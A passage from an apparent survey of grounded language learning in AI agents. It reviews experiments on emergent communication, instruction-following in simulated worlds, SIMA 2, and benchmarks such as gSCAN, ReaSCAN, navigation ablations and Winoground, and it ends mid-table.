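Agents' signals may not mean what they appear to mean. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that learned to communicate about photographs of about 500 kinds of object. The signals looked as if they might name kinds such as dogs or cars, but the agents did nearly as well when researchers replaced the photographs with random visual noise, so they had probably been comparing shallow features such as brightness. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), the agents act in separate environments and can coordinate without interpreting the signals in the same way.

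The codes also differ from human languages in the kinds of effort they save. People generally use short words for common things. In one study that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, agents gave the most common inputs the longest messages, because they weren't penalized for length and longer messages were easier to tell apart. Another study found that agents, like people, tend to divide up meanings in ways that keep complexity low. Simulations can show that a particular pressure to save effort is enough to produce an economical code, but they can't establish that human languages developed under the same pressure.

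*Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication* (Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues, 2024) compared such codes with English. Both agents saw two objects from the same photograph, and the sender had to indicate one of them. When training rewarded only success, the agents were right 95% of the time. However, their signals had no stable meaning outside the context and matched English names poorly, scoring 0.84 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst).

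Gualdoni and colleagues trained 270 pairs of agents under different weightings of three objectives and compared the resulting vocabularies with English. The closest match came from giving 98% of the weight to whether the receiver could reconstruct the sender's representation of the target, 1.5% to keeping the code simple and 0.5% to success. The score improved to 0.55 and the vocabulary was about as large as the English one, but success fell to 72%. The result shows that these pressures can produce a vocabulary somewhat like that of English, but not that they shaped English. The agents could send only one word at a time, whereas a person who found "player" too vague could say "the player on the left".

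## Agents trained to follow instructions in simulated worlds

The receiver in a signalling game is given a short list of candidates, but an agent in a simulated room has to find the objects, tell them apart and walk to the right one. A reward at the end may be the only sign that it understood the instruction. The main experiments on learning words this way date from 2017 to 2020, and their agents were far weaker than current ones. Those agents started without any language, so they learned whatever they knew about words in the room, whereas the leading systems now learn from text first.

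### Learning words from reward

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017) trained an agent that received a written instruction and saw its surroundings as a stream of small colour images. The agent was a single neural network with four modules. The vision module turned each image into a vector, and the language module read the instruction word by word and turned it into a second vector. A mixing module combined the two. The action module, which had a memory of earlier moments, then assigned a probability to each possible movement and estimated how much reward the agent could expect.

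In the simplest task, the agent stood in a room with two objects and received a single word, such as "pencil" or "striped". It got a reward of 1 for choosing the object that matched the word and −1 for choosing the other, and the episode ended after 300 steps if it had chosen neither. The 59 words described shapes, colours, surface patterns, relative sizes and relative shades.

Training compared the reward with the agent's own estimate. Leaving aside a discount for delay,

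advantage = reward received − reward expected

A positive advantage makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose an agent early in training chooses objects at random, so its expected reward is 0. It receives the word "pencil" and happens to wander into the pencil. The advantage is 1, so training makes every movement in that walk more likely, including the wrong turns. The reward carries no information about which movements mattered or whether the word mattered at all.

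With reward alone, the agent had learned nothing after millions of episodes. Hermann and colleagues therefore added prediction tasks, which gave the network something to learn from while it explored. In one, it predicted the next image from the current image and the agent's movement. In another, it predicted the words of the instruction from the image. Two more trained it to predict rewards and to improve its estimates by replaying past experience. The agent with all four tasks learned fastest. The published curves average only the best five of 16 settings for each version, so they don't show how well the design usually works.

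The instruction always described something in the room, so predicting it from the image is close to the cross-situational learning that people did with words like "fep". Saying that this agent learned its words from reward is therefore a little misleading.

Much of the agents' slow start came from having to learn to see objects and steer towards them. Hermann and colleagues taught 20 new shape words to an agent that knew no words, an agent that already knew two other words, and an agent that already knew 20 others. The agent with two words learned much faster than the one with none, mainly because it already had these skills. The agent with 20 words learned faster still.

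### Relative words and word order

Hermann and colleagues also taught their agent the relative words "larger" and "smaller" using pairs of objects of the same shape, drawn from ten shapes such as balls and chairs. The agent chose correctly almost every time with five new shapes, including mugs and ladders. This suggests that it had learned to compare the two objects, although judging absolute size might have been enough if the simulator used only a few sizes. The agent was less accurate when applying "lighter" and "darker" to new colours, but still did better than chance.

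After training on about 90% of the possible pairs of a colour and a shape, the agent could also understand the remaining pairs. It did so even when it had never received a colour or shape word by itself, so it must have worked out "pink" from phrases such as "pink chair".

None of this required the agent to use word order, but two later tasks sometimes did. In one, the agent received instructions like "pick the red object next to the green object". The room could hold several objects of each colour, but only one red object stood next to a green one. An agent that ignored word order could find that pair but not tell which object to pick, because "pick the green object next to the red object" contains the same words. If both instructions were equally common, it could succeed at most half the time. Hermann and colleagues report that their agent learned to solve the task, so it almost certainly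 used the order of the colour words.

The other task asked for an object of one colour in a room with a floor of another colour. Here the scene could often make word order unnecessary. An agent needs word order to tell "the red object in the blue room" from "the blue object in the red room" only if both objects exist. If the red room contains nothing blue, the words "red", "blue", "object" and "room" identify the target in any order. Hermann and colleagues did not report how often the scenes contained both objects, or what happened when they scrambled the instructions.

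The instructions also came from fixed templates that always put the target's colour in the same position, so an agent could succeed by learning what each position was for. This requires only word order, the middle level of the ladder, and not grammatical marking or nested phrases.

The agent needed a curriculum to learn these tasks. It could learn them together in a single room, with the floor colour standing in for a second room, but it failed when it started from scratch in two rooms joined by a corridor. It succeeded there only after training in the single room.

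### Word meanings relative to a world

In *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2018), the agent moves around a seven-by-seven grid while a simulated teacher gives it commands and asks it questions. The researchers treat a word as a procedure for picking out referents, so a word's meaning depends on the world in which the agent learned it, and some ordinary words may have no meaning there. The researchers aimed for "in-context" meanings, whether or not these would suit other situations.

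In the grid world, an agent can use "avocado" correctly if it can tell pictures of avocados from pictures of 118 other kinds of object. It doesn't need to know that avocados are edible or softer than rocks. If no object in the grid weighed more than another, "heavy" would pick out nothing. This kind of context-dependence differs from that of "the small one", whose referent changes from scene to scene. "Avocado" picks out the same things in every scene of the grid world, but may not do so outside it.

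Yu and colleagues built a particular way of linking words to places into their network. If hₙ is the vector for what the agent sees at location n, and u is the vector for a word, the basic score is

score(u, n) = hₙ · u

The score for "apple" should be highest where there is an apple. The network can then use the map for "northwest" to shift the map for "apple", which moves its attention to the square northwest of the apple. The part of the network that chooses movements receives the resulting map and the image, but not the sentence. The researchers supplied no parse trees, so the network had to learn which words to use and in what order.

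The network used the same scores to answer questions. When asked what was in the northeast, it chose the word with the highest score at that location. The agent could therefore immediately follow a command containing a word it had seen only as an answer. The table shows the results when the researchers held out half of the word pairs or half of the object words from the training commands and questions.

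| What the test sentences contained | Commands carried out | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar words and combinations | 90.5% | 99.7% |
| New combinations of words | 84.3% | 97.8% |
| Words met only as answers | 85.2% | 97.7% |

Two competing networks without this word-by-word link did almost as well on familiar sentences and fairly well on new combinations, but badly on words they had met only as answers. Even when such words made up only an eighth of the object words, success on commands fell by as much as 80%.

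One of the competing networks also learned to ignore the objects' names when the teacher told it to go between two of them. It looked for any two objects with a suitable gap between them, which works as long as the map contains only one such pair.

### What a richer environment adds

Systematic generalization means correctly handling new combinations of familiar words. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Many researchers concluded that neural networks need special mechanisms for combining symbols. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues asked how much an ordinary network could achieve in rich enough surroundings.

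The first experiments tested verbs in a simulated 3D room. The agent learned to find every object in a set but practiced lifting only some of them. It then lifted the others with near-perfect accuracy. In a harder version, it practiced lifting every object but putting only about 20 of them on a bed or a tray. When told to put ten other objects there, it succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Hill and colleagues built a similar task in a flat grid to find out whether the 3D room had helped. In both worlds, the agent practised putting three objects on a bed and lifting seven others, and the test was to put those seven on the bed. They trained five agents in each condition.

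| What the agent saw | Success in training | Success with the seven held-out objects |
|---|---|---|
| The whole grid from above | 99% | 40% |
| The part of the grid around the agent | 93% | 60% |
| A 3D room from the agent's viewpoint | 99% | 63% |

Centring the grid on the agent accounted for most of the difference between the flat and 3D worlds. When the view is centred on the agent, a bed two squares to its left always appears in the same place in the image, whereas in a fixed view from above it can appear almost anywhere. The consistent position makes what the agent learns about carrying one object easier to reuse with another.

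The self-centred view also hid part of the room, which might have forced the agent to form better memories. Hill and colleagues tested this by enlarging the view until the whole room was always visible. The agent's success rate was 64%, so hiding part of the room did not explain the improvement. In the fixed view, making the agent visible behind whatever it carried did not help.

The number of practice objects seems to have mattered more than the third dimension. In the 3D room, the agent scored 63% after putting three objects and more than 90% after putting about 20. The task with about 20 objects also included the tray, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap between them is much larger than the three-point gap between the 3D room and the self-centred grid.

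Moving around also helped. An agent that could walk up to two coloured objects identified new combinations of colour and shape every time, while a network that saw only the first image of each episode got 80% right. The still-image network also made mistakes on the combinations it had trained on, presumably because it saw the objects only from a distance, so this poorer view probably explains some of the gap.

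Negation was much harder. The agent learned instructions such as "find a box" and "find a not box" in rooms with two objects, where the second meant finding the object that was not a box. The researchers then tested it on negated words that it had seen only in positive instructions. After practising negation with 6 words, it was right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 60% with 40 words and 78% with 100.

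Hill and colleagues suspect that the agent trained on 6 words had not learned "not" as a separate operation. It may have memorised "not box" as a name for the other familiar objects, which would not help it follow "not racket". Training on more words made this memorising harder and the general rule more useful. Even so, the best agent chose the object it should have avoided in more than a fifth of the tests. Such an error could be serious in a robot told not to touch something.

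The last experiment tested whether the agents learned to generalize from the regular language of their instructions. Each episode had eight objects, four of one type and four of another, and only one type earned a reward. One agent received the name of the right type, such as "red square". The other received no words and had to pick an object to see whether it earned a reward. To compare them fairly, Hill and colleagues counted only the episodes in which the first choice was correct.

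Both agents did much better than chance with new combinations of colour and shape. The agent without language did somewhat worse at first, both in training and on new combinations, but the difference became negligible with more training. So regular language was not the only source of generalization, at least in this task. However, the first reward gave the agent without language much the same information as the instruction gave the other agent, and neither task required grammar. The researchers describe the comparison as inconclusive and did not repeat it for putting or negation.

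### Names that last for one episode

In most of these experiments, a word like "cup" referred to cups throughout. In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow* (Hill, Tieleman and colleagues, 2020), the program assigned new names in every episode, so a "dax" could be a teddy bear in one episode and a vase in the next. Each episode began with three objects, drawn from a set of 30, in a 3D room. When the agent fixed its gaze on one of them, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The program then moved everything and gave an instruction such as "Pick up a dax".

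Across episodes, then, the word "dax" carries no information about which object to pick up. An agent that remembers the start of the current episode can use the word to choose the right one of three objects. The relevant context is an earlier event, so an agent without that memory would have to guess, even with a perfect view of the room during the instruction.

Psychologists use the term "fast mapping" for learning a word from a single encounter. Hill and colleagues compared several kinds of memory, with and without an extra task of reconstructing the images and words the network received. Guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

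| Type of memory | Reward only | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| A single vector, updated at each step | 33% | 61% |
| Stored vectors that mix image and words | 34% | 64% |
| A transformer that can look back over 1,024 steps | 32% | 98% |
| Stored images, each labelled with the words of that moment | 33% | 98% |

The labelled memory, which the researchers designed for this purpose, works like an illustrated dictionary. When the agent receives "Pick up a dax", it looks for labels that resemble the instruction, retrieves the images stored with them and searches the room for a matching object. The transformer, a standard type of network, could learn to do the same. When Hill and colleagues cut both memories to 100 steps, roughly the length of an episode, the labelled memory still scored 98%, but the transformer fell to 73%.

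The skill transferred well to new objects if the agent had trained on at least 20. It transferred less well to episodes with more objects than in training. An agent trained with three objects per episode got about 70% right with five and about 50% with eight, where guessing would give 20% and 12.5%. When the instruction required a different object of the same category, such as another kind of chair, the agent got about 55% right, and practice on this task raised that to 88%.

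Hill and colleagues also combined temporary names with permanent words, in instructions such as "put the dax on the bed". "Put" and "bed" kept their usual meanings, while the meaning of "dax" depended on what had happened in the last minute or so. The agent followed such instructions almost perfectly after practising them, and its performance was still well above chance when it had only practised lifting newly named objects.

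The conditions were very favourable. The name appeared exactly when the agent was looking at the right object, whereas parents in the BabyView recordings rarely talked about what their child was looking at. The agent also needed a billion training steps before it could learn a name at once. Only one word in "Pick up a dax" ever changed, so the experiment tested memory much more than grammar.

### Language from text

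An agent that learns its vocabulary only from instructions in a simulated room can't understand a word those instructions never use, such as "mug" when they always use "cup". Training the agent's language network on text helps because "cup" and "mug" occur in similar sentences, so the network gives them similar vectors. An agent that learns how to respond to "cup" will then respond to "mug" in roughly the same way. The method works less well for words like "left" and "right", which also occur in similar sentences but require different actions.

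According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025), researchers first gave agents word vectors from text-trained networks, then vectors for whole sentences, which helped the agents understand new instructions. Later they turned pretrained models directly into agents. These agents, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), take in images and an instruction and produce movements.

SIMA 1, from 2024, followed short instructions such as "go to the campfire" in several commercial video games. It used pretrained vision networks but learned language from scratch, so it was limited to the vocabulary of the people who annotated its training games. SIMA 2 is instead a version of Google's Gemini model that the same team trained further on gameplay. It sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, as a person would.

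Much of the training data came from people playing the games. Some described their actions after playing. Others worked in pairs, with one person watching the screen and telling the other what to do. The paired data is closer to ordinary instruction because the speaker and hearer saw the same scene and the words came before the actions.

SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate in games that both had trained on. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all the gameplay instructions it trained on were in English, and it interpreted an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as an instruction to chop down a tree. In Minecraft, which neither agent had trained on, SIMA 1 completed two of 50 types of task and SIMA 2 completed 26. These results don't isolate the effect of learning language from text, because SIMA 2 also had better vision, could reason in words before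 acting and had additional training with rewards.

Training on text and images alone did not produce a competent player either. Without training on gameplay, the small Gemini model behind SIMA 2 succeeded at 3.2% of tasks, and a larger one at 7.0%. The models probably struggled more with the controls than with the language, since they had to play in real time with a keyboard and mouse.

### Can surroundings replace built-in structure?

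Hill, Lampinen and colleagues suggested that systematic generalization may emerge when an agent acts in a rich environment, without any special mechanism for combining symbols. Their experiments support this for new combinations of a familiar verb and a familiar noun. But they provide almost no evidence about grammar, because an agent could pass every test while ignoring word order. If the bed is fixed and the pencil is not, the words "pencil", "bed" and "put" can only mean "put the pencil on the bed". Even "not" can be understood without word order if the instruction names a single object.

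The "next to" task is better evidence because an ordinary network learned to use word order without any built-in grammar. But it learned this for only one template with six colours, which is much simpler than understanding relative clauses.

Other results show that the agent's design still mattered. The agent that learned 59 words needed extra prediction tasks, and fast mapping needed a memory that could find an image from a word. In Yu and colleagues' network, a built-in link between words and places let the agent follow a command that contained a newly learned answer. These aids produced abilities that the environment alone had not, though they aren't grammatical rules.

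Some of the environment's advantages are also hard to separate from the designers' choices. Anything with eyes naturally sees the world from its own position, but in a grid, designers create that view when they prepare the image. Yu and colleagues always placed their agent at the centre because this made navigation easier to learn, and Hill and colleagues' biggest improvement in the grid came from much the same choice.

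SIMA 1 is the strongest evidence that rich surroundings are not enough. It trained in large, varied 3D games, far richer than a room with a bed and a tray, but it remained limited to short instructions and its annotators' vocabulary. Using a model trained on enormous amounts of text removed this limit. Nobody wrote grammatical rules for that model, so its success doesn't support built-in grammar either. It suggests that agents can learn linguistic structure from language itself, and then need the environment mainly to learn how to act on it.

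### Short instructions to current agents

When the SIMA Team told SIMA 2 to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house down the street. It needed general knowledge to infer the color, and the scene to identify the house. In another test, the team drew a tree and asked the agent to find one and interact with it appropriately. The agent found a tree and chopped it down, which is the usual thing to do with trees in these games but would be inappropriate in a park.

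SIMA 2 can also ask a question when a request is ambiguous, but the team reports no figures for how often it asks or how often it should have. The examples show that the agent can resolve an indirect description, but not how reliably it does so.

A larger model can also resolve the vagueness before the instruction reaches the agent. The SIMA Team had Gemini Pro watch the recent video and break a bigger goal into short instructions for SIMA 2. Given a diagram of how to build a campfire, the two models gathered materials and built one. SIMA 2 therefore receives fairly explicit language, and Gemini Pro does most of the interpreting of the situation.

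Agents can now pursue very briefly stated goals. In Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, four agents received the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. It was clear what the goal referred to, but it included almost nothing about how to reach it. The agents worked out the intermediate steps themselves, from stone tools to a portal into another dimension, and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 605 deaths. They controlled their players by writing 2,783 programs, so the result is stronger evidence of planning and general knowledge than of linking words to images.

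Benchmark instructions often leave agents little to infer from their surroundings. The prompts in *GameWorld* (2026) spell out the rules of the game, the available controls and the task before the agent sees the screen. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the benchmark covers 170 tasks in 34 games, and the models scored below both human participants. The survey contrasts GameWorld with ARC-AGI-3, whose games have no natural-language instructions, so players have to discover the rules by acting.

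*VagueBench* (Qu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on instructions that leave out details the agent could get from elsewhere. The researchers shortened 1,303 instructions for tasks in a simulated home. For example, "Heat up the bread with the microwave" became "heat the bread", and "take the cup from the fridge" became "take the cup". Three people independently checked each pair of original and shortened instructions, and the researchers kept a pair only if all three agreed that the task was the same and that the short version was unambiguous in the scene.

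Success rates fell by an average of eight percentage points across six systems. GPT-4o, the best of them, dropped from 49.1% to 39.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B dropped from 43.5% to 28.4%. Part of GPT-4o's decline came from producing empty plans, which it did 18.9% of the time, up from 10.3%. Leaving out an object's location caused a relatively small drop in success, from 61.9% to 47.7%, while leaving out descriptive details of the object cut success almost in half, from 35.6% to 19.3%.

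Qu and colleagues interpret the drop as reliance on details that the agents should not need. That reading is reasonable, but the details may also have helped for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. "With the microwave" is a step in a plan as well as a description, and a weak planner may fail without it even if it understands the goal. The systems are also old by the standards of late 2026, and they failed at more than half the tasks even with full instructions. In a trial with a real robot arm, the drop was larger, from five successes in ten to one in ten, when "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table" became "put the earphones on the table". Ten attempts per version are too few for a reliable estimate of the size of the effect.

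## Tests that remove or scramble the words

VagueBench shortened its instructions but kept them readable. Other researchers have deleted whole classes of words, changed the word order or withheld the instruction altogether, and then measured how much worse the agent did. This kind of test is called an ablation.

If an agent does just as well without some linguistic information, its task did not require that information, at least in the scenes where it was tested. A drop in performance is weaker evidence that the task did require it, because a damaged instruction can also disrupt an agent just by being unfamiliar. One control is to delete the same number of words at random and compare the drop in performance.

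People often confuse three conclusions from such tests, and each needs different evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The task does not need structure | An agent without access to word order succeeds, or each command has only one possible reading in its scene, whatever the order of its words |
| The model does not use structure | The trained model does the same thing when a change of order should change the answer |
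| The model cannot use structure | The model still fails after training on examples where structure decides the answer |

Even the last kind of evidence covers only one agent design and one way of training it. If an agent ignores word order after training only on tasks that don't need it, that is no evidence about what the agent could have learned.

### gSCAN

In *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) introduced gSCAN. An agent in a six-by-six grid of coloured circles, squares and cylinders receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle cautiously". It has to produce a sequence of steps and turns, and the answer counts only if the whole sequence is right. The scene affects what the words require, since "small" depends on the other objects and a heavy object needs two pushes to move one square.

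After more than 300,000 demonstrations, a standard neural network got 97.7% of ordinary test commands right. It did much worse on combinations held out of training. It scored 55% when a command named a "yellow square", with scores varying widely between runs, and 35% when "small" referred to a circle of a size never called small in training. It scored zero when the target lay to the south-west, a direction missing from the training data.

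*ReaSCAN* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that gSCAN commands can in principle be understood without word order, so these failures may not be evidence that the network could not handle linguistic structure. Each command consists of a verb, a noun with an optional size and colour, and an optional adverb. Someone who received the words of "walk to the red square cautiously" in random order could rebuild only one command from them.

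Many scenes did not require all the words. In the yellow-square test, the agent needed both colour and shape to identify the target in 62.7% of examples. Colour alone was enough in 25.2%, shape alone in 10.6%, and either one in 1.4%. An agent that knew "yellow" but not "square" could therefore be certain of the target about a quarter of the time. A similar test with red squares required both properties in 62.5% of examples.

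Most of the distractors did not matter either. If the command asks for the small red circle, the only distractor that matters is a larger red circle. Changing the colour, shape or size of everything else would not affect the answer, as long as no second candidate appeared.

Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, worked out how a very small network can combine a colour with a shape. They trained a transformer with one attention layer to find objects from descriptions such as "red cylinder", and then examined its weights. The score it gives to grid square i is approximately

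score(i) = 2 + Σ match(word j, object in square i), summed over the words j

A red cylinder gets a large contribution from both words, but a blue cylinder or a red circle gets a large contribution from only one. The sum of the contributions is the same whichever word comes first. This network found every target, including those whose combination of colour and shape it had not trained on.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, found that a larger, general-purpose transformer also performed strongly on most of the benchmark's tests. The poor scores of 2020 therefore reflected the particular networks tested and were not evidence about word order.

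### A grid where order matters

Wu and colleagues built ReaSCAN to remove these loopholes. They added relative clauses to the commands and chose distractors that an agent would mistake for the target if it misunderstood a particular part of the command. The small grid below, where all four squares are green, is an example.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Square A | Square B | Red circle |
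| Row 2 | Square C | Square D | Blue circle |
| Row 3 | Blue cylinder | Red cylinder | Empty |

Suppose the command is "walk to the square that is in the same column as the blue cylinder and in the same row as the red circle". The blue cylinder is in column 1 and the red circle is in row 1, so the target is A. If "blue" and "red" are swapped, the command contains the same words but the target is D. An agent that received only a bag of words could not tell whether the target was A or D.

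The other two squares reveal different mistakes. An agent that understood only the part about the column could not choose between A and C, and one that understood only the part about the row could not choose between A and B. An agent that mistook "blue" for "red" in the first clause would also tend to choose B.

Real ReaSCAN grids are six by six and contain up to 16 objects. A program checks that exactly one object fits each command. The table shows how often two networks, trained separately for each row, produced the right sequence of actions. The standard network is the type that Ruis and colleagues had used. The graph network explicitly represents how the objects relate to one another.

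| Commands and distractors | Standard network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| No relative clause | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| One relative clause | 61.3% | 97.2% |
| Two relative clauses | 52.8% | 96.9% |
| Two relative clauses, random distractors | 89.8% | 98.0% |

The commands in the last two rows have the same grammar, but the standard network scored 37 points higher when the distractors were random. With random distractors, it could presumably find most targets from part of the command. So a task with complicated sentences tests grammar only if the scene also contains the objects that a careless reader would choose.

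The standard network's low score may partly reflect errors other than trouble with word order, though. ReaSCAN also has distractors for missed clauses and misread colours, and the averages don't separate these errors. The score for two clauses also had a standard deviation of almost 15 points between runs. The graph network's 96.9% is easier to interpret. It must have used word order, because a network that ignored it could not score that high on commands like the one above.

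### "And" and "that is"

The graph network failed badly on one type of command that Wu and colleagues had held out. All the two-clause commands in training joined the clauses with "and", while this test joined them with "that is". The change affects which object the last clause describes:

- "the square that is in the same row as the cylinder and in the same column as the circle"
- "the square that is in the same row as the cylinder that is in the same column as the circle"

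The square shares a column with the circle in the first description, and the cylinder does in the second. The graph network got only 22.1% of the nested commands right, and Wu and colleagues concluded that it could not generalize to them.

Sikarwar and colleagues showed that the test was unfair. Their own transformer scored 27.3% on it, compared with an average of 82.2% across all seven ReaSCAN tests. When they replaced the second "that is" with "and", the transformer gave the same answer 93% of the time. It had evidently treated both expressions as adding another fact about the target. That reading is wrong in English, but nothing in the training data contradicted it.

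Sikarwar and colleagues then included nested commands in training and tested the transformer on commands nested one level deeper, and it got 85.6% right. The transformer was therefore able to learn the difference between "and" and "that is", even though it had failed to use it earlier. They did not repeat this experiment with the graph network, so the original conclusion could still be true of that network.

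The smallest network did have a real limit. Some descriptions related one object to another, such as a circle of the same colour as a particular square. On a held-out combination of colour and shape, a network with one attention layer found 31.9% of the targets, while one with two layers found 99.4%. A single layer seems unable to identify one object and then use it to find another. This is better evidence that the one-layer network cannot do the task, because it lacked only the second layer.

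By late 2024, the nested commands were no longer hard. *NeSyCoCo* (Kamali, Barezi and Kordjamshidi, 2024) used a language model to translate each command into a small logical program, which other networks then applied to the objects. The system found the right target for 95.9% of the nested commands and 97.5% on average, although the paper did not test whether it could also navigate there. Because the language model had already learned from text what "that is" means, the test no longer measured whether an agent could learn this from the grid.

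The system still had trouble with size words, because it judged whether an object was "small" without comparing it with the others.

### Navigation without vision or language

Agents that follow directions through photographs of real buildings have shown weaknesses similar to those of agents in grid worlds. In *Shifting the Baseline*, Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) trained such agents without images, without instructions, or without both. Every agent still received its previous action and the list of possible moves. In the main task, Room-to-Room, people wrote the instructions, such as "walk past the bar and turn right".

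The researchers trained the agents in two ways. In one, the agent always moved along the correct route, whatever it predicted. In the other, it followed its own predictions and learned to get back on course. The table gives the percentage of routes that ended near the goal.

| What the agent received | Correct routes, new houses | Own routes, new houses | Own routes, familiar houses |
|---|---|---|---|
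| Images and instruction | 19.6% | 21.8% | 38.6% |
| Instruction only | 22.1% | 13.9% | 15.4% |
| Images only | 16.6% | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% | 4.1% |

When trained on correct routes (first column), the agent without images did slightly better than the full agent. The full agent clearly did best with the other training method, so the images contained useful information that training on correct routes had not taught the agent to use in new houses.

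In familiar houses, an agent that never received an instruction reached the goal 30.6% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the full agent. It had probably learned where routes in those houses tended to go. Features of a scene that let a policy guess its task this way, without the instruction, are called visual shortcuts. Researchers now test robot policies for the same problem by giving them blank instructions.

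Thomason and colleagues also tested question answering. On one set of questions about simulated houses, a network that saw no images answered 48.8% correctly, compared with 64.0% for the full network. It could guess from the question alone because some answers were so common. Half of the answers to "What color is the bathtub?", for example, were "grey". The designers of another set had randomized its scenes, which made both the question and the image necessary. On that set, a network without images was right 41.7% of the time, no better than always giving the most common answer, while the full network scored 88.3%.

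### Hiding objects and directions

An agent that needs its instruction may still use only part of it. In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) hid either the object words or the direction words in the instructions given to trained agents. As a control, they hid the same number of random words. The table gives the relative change in success for three of their nine agents, so −20% means the agent succeeded a fifth less often.

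| Agent and setting | Object words | Random control | Direction words | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREVALENT, indoors | −20% | −8% | −11% | −3% |
| HAMT, indoors with longer instructions | −32% | −23% | −28% | −9% |
| ARC, city streets | −36% | −55% | −90% | −23% |

Removing random words lowered ARC's success rate more than removing object names did, probably because some of the random words were direction words. Without this control, ARC would appear to rely on object names. Its success rate was only 15% before any words were removed, and it almost always failed without direction words. The indoor agents used both object names and direction words.

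Zhu and colleagues hid the words only after training, so these results don't show whether the agents could have learned to manage without them. Hiding "left" also removes a word but no grammar, so the experiment is more about vocabulary than sentence structure.

Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*, found agents that ignored direction words almost completely. The researchers hid words and also swapped "left" and "right" throughout the instructions. An agent that followed the altered instructions would often go the wrong way and miss the original goal.

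| Change to the instruction | VLN-BERT | AirBert | Recurrent-VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 66.5% | 62.8% |
| Nouns hidden | 43.7% | 49.9% | 43.9% |
| "Left" and "right" hidden | 55.6% | 65.8% | 54.7% |
| "Left" and "right" exchanged | 56.1% | 66.0% | 46.7% |

VLN-BERT and AirBert choose among up to 30 complete routes. Hahn and colleagues suggest that they match the nouns in an instruction with the pictures along each route. If only one route passes a piano and ends at a sink, those two nouns identify it and the turns are redundant. Recurrent-VLN-BERT chooses one step at a time, before it has seen what lies ahead, so words like "left" are more useful to it. It did worse when the instructions gave the wrong direction than when they gave none, which suggests that it had learned what the direction words meant and was not just disrupted by unusual input.

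Ignoring a wrong "left" can be reasonable. A person told to turn left at a piano, in a house where the only way past it is to the right, would assume the speaker had made a mistake. But VLN-BERT and AirBert did just as well with every direction word reversed, so they evidently ignored those words rather than weighing them against the scene.

In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) criticized tests that score whole routes, because one early mistake can ruin every later step. They led the navigation agent HAMT along part of a route, added a short instruction such as "Turn right and walk forward", and recorded the probability it gave to each possible next step. Adding the instruction lowered the average probability of stopping from about 65% to 19% and made HAMT much more likely to go in the direction named. HAMT still had a bias towards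 walking straight ahead, which was the most common move in its training data. It responded only modestly to instructions that named an object or a room.

### Captions with the same words

A related test measures whether a model can tell apart two sentences that contain the same words. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 sets of two pictures and two captions, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores each pairing of a picture and a caption, and passes a set if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones. Random scores would pass 16.7% of the sets on average.

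People passed 85.5% of the sets. The best model passed 14.5%, and CLIP, a widely used model that turns pictures and captions into vectors and compares them, passed 8%. None of these models was a true bag of words, which would pass no sets because it gives both captions the same score and ties count as failures. Some models did worse than chance partly because they scored one picture higher whichever caption they were given.

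*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) likens models with this weakness to bags of words. CLIP's training probably explains the weakness. CLIP learns through the same kind of matching as the models trained on a child's view, and the captions of other pictures nearly always contain different words, so it can choose correctly without knowing what surrounds what. According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), the problem arises when CLIP compares text with images, not within either one. If so, CLIP already has information about order but fails to use it when matching text with images.

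Tests of text models had raised the same doubt. Sinha and colleagues, cited by Thrush and colleagues, found that a language model pretrained without word-order information scored about the same on many tests. But many of those tests probably did not require word order, as Mahowald and colleagues suggested.

Winoground requires models to understand word order, but they can also fail it for other reasons. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of Winoground's sets needed complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text. One caption, "it starts with Z and ends with A", goes with a picture of a zebra. A model could understand the word order of this caption and still fail to match it to the picture.

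Small models that compare separate vectors have improved little. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports 13.3% for the largest version of SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type as CLIP. *BEiTScore* (2026) describes a model that processes the picture and caption together and consistently beats chance. Several of the models that failed in 2022 also processed the two together, so that isn't enough by itself.

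Large general-purpose models do far better. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 passed 69.8% of the sets. A model that ignored word order could not come close to that score. GPT-4.1 is old by late-2026 standards, so its result is a poor guide to the limits of current models.

Zhu, Zhang and Tang argue that the usual scoring rule hides some of what models know. Suppose a model gives these scores:

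| | Caption 1 (correct for picture 1) | Caption 2 (correct for picture 2) |
|---|---|---|
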